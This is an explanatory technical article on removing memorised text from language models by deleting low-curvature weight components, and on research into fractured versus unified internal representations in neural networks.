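The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. A single matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 weights would need a table with $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it records the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output, then estimates the curvature as

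$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \text{average of } gg^{\top}, \quad A = \text{average of } aa^{\top}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. In the example, the two smaller tables have 116 million entries in total. *AI Engram* (2026) explains that the approximation ignores interactions between layers and treats activations and gradients within a layer as independent.

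The procedure for OLMo-2 7B had four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens and compute $G$ and $A$ for matrices in its feed-forward layers.
2. Find the main directions of each table. Call them $u_i$ for $G$, with strengths $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ for $A$, with strengths $\mu_j$. Each pair defines a component of the weight matrix that reads from $v_j$ and writes to $u_i$.
3. Rank the components by estimated curvature, $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
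4. Keep components from the top of the ranking until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

If the strengths were 4 and 1 for $G$ and 5 and 1 for $A$, the four components would have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 67% of the total, so the edit would keep it and delete the other three.

Before deleting anything, the researchers checked whether the model relied more on low-curvature directions when processing memorised text, meaning text it could complete verbatim for 48 tokens. At the input to layer 22's feed-forward block, activity along the lowest-curvature half of the directions was 23% stronger on memorised text than on other text. Activity along the highest-curvature tenth was 26% stronger on the other text. These differences are clear but moderate, so the model evidently uses both high- and low-curvature directions for both kinds of text.

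### Removing the low-curvature components

Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared the results with those of two other methods. One ranks components by size (their singular values) without measuring curvature. The other, BalancedSubnet, is given passages that the model should forget and learns which weights to switch off.

| OLMo-2 7B | Web passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
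|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet mostly removed the kind of text it had been trained on, whereas the curvature edit also removed most of the quotations. The curvature edit needs no list of memorised passages, although the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit. The singular-value method did almost as well on this model, so the result is only weak evidence that curvature is the best way to find memorised material. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the billion-weight version, which still reproduced 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after the singular-value edit.

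The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by 20%. One reason may be that the ranking ignores each component's size. By the formula for the rise in loss, deleting a component of size 10 with curvature 0.1 raises the loss ten times as much as deleting one of size 1 with curvature 1. The formula also applies to small changes, and deleting a component can be a large one. The edit didn't remove all the memorised text either. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of the passages the model recited exactly rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

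A vision transformer provided a cleaner test because the researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels, so they knew exactly what it had to memorise. After the edit, the model gave 3.5% of these images their memorised label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model had retained the correct answers alongside the memorised ones, as did the addition network that Du and colleagues trained on wrong sums. In similar networks, stronger weight decay during training generally separated memorised images from others more sharply.

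### Facts, sums and logic

The edited language model lost some abilities and kept others:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
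| The same trivia task with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 100% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but left GSM8K at 61.0% and TriviaQA at 76.6%. The larger losses therefore come from removing these components rather than from general damage to the weights.

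On one maths problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit's effect on factual recall depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models are less reliable on facts with few supporting documents.

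Merullo and colleagues place these abilities on a continuum from recitation through arithmetic and remembered facts to logical reasoning. The order is informative, but part of it may come from how the tests score answers. If the edited model had an independent 93% chance of getting each token right, it would complete only 3% of the 48-token passages. The quotations required eight tokens, so a score of 16% corresponds to about 80% per token, which is within the range for closed-book facts. But length can't fully explain the order, since the model also wrote out several steps for the logic problems.

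The evidence for intact reasoning is weaker than the table suggests. On some logic tasks the original model was barely better than guessing, so there was little reasoning ability to lose. For example, it scored 34.8% at tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gives about 33%. The improvement on true-or-false expressions is 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues give the example "False or not True and False", which the original model got wrong and the edited model got right. But the edited model's working still treats "False or not True" as true. It reached the right answer because it also joined the parts with "and" where the original used "or".

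The categories also do not cleanly separate memory from reasoning. Multiple-choice psychology questions draw on remembered facts, yet accuracy on them rose from 42.7% to 43.7%, perhaps because recognising an answer requires less precise recall than producing one. Models can also rely on memory in tasks that provide a source text. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people and things in documents with fictitious ones, and every model it tested became less accurate on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement.

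### Superficial or only rarely used?

Average curvature combines how sharply an input depends on a direction with how many inputs depend on it. If a share $p$ of the inputs use a direction and each has curvature $c$ there, the average is $p \times c$. A multiplication procedure that runs on one token in a thousand, with a curvature of 10, would average 0.01. This is lower than the 0.1 for each memorised item in the earlier example, even if the procedure works for every pair of numbers. Low curvature therefore means that a direction is rarely used in this sample of text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that such directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure as well as narrow patterns.

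Measuring curvature on arithmetic alone could distinguish a procedure shared by all sums from individually stored sums. The shared procedure would then rank near the top by curvature, while the components for individual stored sums would stay near the bottom.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of data used to measure curvature does matter. They studied networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature matrix without K-FAC, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images and kept only the top directions across the network, the classifier began to ignore the wrong labels. When the sample included mislabelled images, this effect disappeared across the network as a whole, though some of it remained in individual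 layers.

The layer mattered as well. In another experiment, the classifier had to memorise 500 images of random noise. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but reduced its accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on photographs from accuracy on noise.

Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which some features are useful and others are noise that happens to match the wrong labels. A useful feature blends into the noise if its variance is below

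$$1 + \sqrt{d/(n-r)},$$

where $d$ is the number of noise features, $r$ the number of useful ones and $n$ the number of examples. With 100 noise features and 400 more examples than useful features, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting low-curvature directions would then discard any useful feature weaker than that along with the memorised noise. In the model, this is worthwhile only if enough labels are wrong.

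*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) instead update language models only along low-curvature directions, to avoid damaging existing abilities. This makes sense if those directions matter little to the data that the developer wants to protect. But arithmetic performance fell after the OLMo-2 edit, which suggests that a sample of general text may give too little weight to a rare skill.

A general skill could also have low curvature because the network has learned it as many narrow mechanisms. If a model counted objects with 100 separate mechanisms, each for one kind of object and each with a curvature of 10 on 1% of the inputs, every mechanism's curvature would average 0.1 across all inputs, the same as a memorised item's. A separate line of research examines whether networks divide skills in this way.

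### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. Researchers can also display any neuron's activity as a picture by plotting its value at each pixel.

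The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered and gradually enlarged the networks that generated the images. Nobody had set the skull as a target. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into regular layers without changing what it computed, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

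In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A neuron can provide this symmetry by computing a function such as $2e^{-x^2} - 1$, which has the same value at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$. Later neurons that depend on this value instead of $x$ itself draw both halves of the face with the same weights. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and become symmetric only in the final layer.

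Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information for one concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each capability has a single mechanism and independent capabilities stay separate.

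The main test is a weight sweep, in which the researchers vary one weight across a range of values and redraw the picture for each value. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks usually distort the picture or change several parts at once.

Single neurons and weights may be the wrong units to examine, because the trained network could contain a tidy representation spread across combinations of neurons. When Kumar and colleagues displayed each layer along its main directions of variation instead, the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also moved groups of weights in random directions, and again only the evolved network's skull changed in meaningful ways. Networks with standard ReLU units were fractured too, so the evolved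 network's unusual mix of activation functions did not cause the fracturing.

These replies are good evidence that the two skull networks differ, but not that gradient descent caused the difference, because the networks also had different histories. Picbreeder's users had bred symmetric patterns and face-like pictures long before the skull appeared, while the trained network had only one picture to match. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a fixed target picture, produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder had. They suggest that the fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

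### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole picture to everything a language model can do, and each pixel to one input. They worry that a model could answer a huge range of questions well and still be fractured inside, which would make it worse at handling new material and at learning. The skull experiment cannot test this, because training on every pixel left no new inputs and neither network had to learn a second picture.

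Limited capacity is also a reason to expect language models to share more. The skull network had enough capacity to draw each half separately, whereas a language model would save capacity by reusing one mechanism. But a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may therefore develop separate arithmetic for calculus before it has any general arithmetic to reuse. They propose training networks on many skulls to find out whether more examples lead to unification.

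Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. It could also replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers, but not in a list of words.

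Such failures are compatible with fracture but don't establish it. A model might have a single procedure for adding a thumb but draw apes' hands too poorly to apply it. The word task is also harder than the number task, because changing "I" to "you" in "I am coming" makes "am" ungrammatical. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are more direct evidence of fracture, though they could be parts of one algorithm.

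By contrast, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found support for the idea that language models build their representations by adding together features from a fixed set. The support came from two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. But a reusable feature does not guarantee a reusable mechanism, because several separate mechanisms could produce the same feature.

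### Training for unified representations

Gradient descent does not always produce a fractured network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised the remaining weights and retrained it. Some of its neurons then developed symmetric patterns. A pruning method that removes neurons resembling others in the same layer had a similar effect, and it reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The depth that gave the best results differed from picture to picture.

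Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. Their "unified factored organizer" is a second network that tries to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times \text{average of } (\hat{r} - r)^2,$$

where $r$ is its activity, $\hat{r}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. The researchers rescale the activity first, which prevents the main network from reducing the error simply by making its activity smaller. They train the organizer only on the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would learn to accommodate the irregular patterns it is supposed to discourage.

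On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced neurons with more symmetric patterns, though the results varied with the random starting weights and the butterfly's body came out slightly wrong. Sheppard and colleagues judged these patterns by eye. For a numerical test, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems, and recorded when it reached 99% accuracy on the other half. The table gives the median number of training steps and how many of eight runs succeeded:

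| What the organizer compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| Each attention link's activity across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| Each neuron's activity across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
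| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The best version therefore made grokking about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it, measured in steps. Each step takes more computation because it also trains the organizer. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the organizer's settings by trial and error but kept weight decay at a single value.

In a control experiment, an organizer with fixed random weights still made grokking two to three times faster when it compressed one layer at a time. Some of the benefit therefore comes from squeezing activity through a narrow bottleneck, which helps even when the organizer has learned nothing about regularity. Grokking was faster still with trained organizers, so learning also helped.

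Faster grokking is good evidence that the pressure favours a general rule on this task. It is less clear that the method would help a language model, which also has to store many facts that follow no rule. Strong pressure towards compressible activity might make those facts harder to learn. The versions that compress a single neuron or attention link across problems also need a fixed place for every possible input, which is impractical for ordinary text.

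### Measuring fracture in large models

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how fractured a large model is. Do and colleagues turned the weight sweep into a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. But a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes, so a high score may reflect redundancy rather than meaningful control. Another limitation is that language models have no single picture that displays all their behaviour.

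In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds, without experiments, that ordinary training systematically produces fractured representations. He notes that there is no standard measure of how far the effects of an edit spread through a model. Such a measure could test for fracture directly. For example, researchers could disable the components that a model needs to count pencils, then check whether it can still count chickens, which it should not be able to do if one mechanism handles both.

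Curvature-based editing might help with such tests, but it has been tested on few models. Merullo and colleagues edited two sizes of one language-model family, along with vision transformers. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation between layers may change qualitatively in larger networks. OLMo-2 7B solved only 29% of the multi-step arithmetic problems before the edit, so its drop in accuracy may not indicate how a model that calculates reliably would respond.
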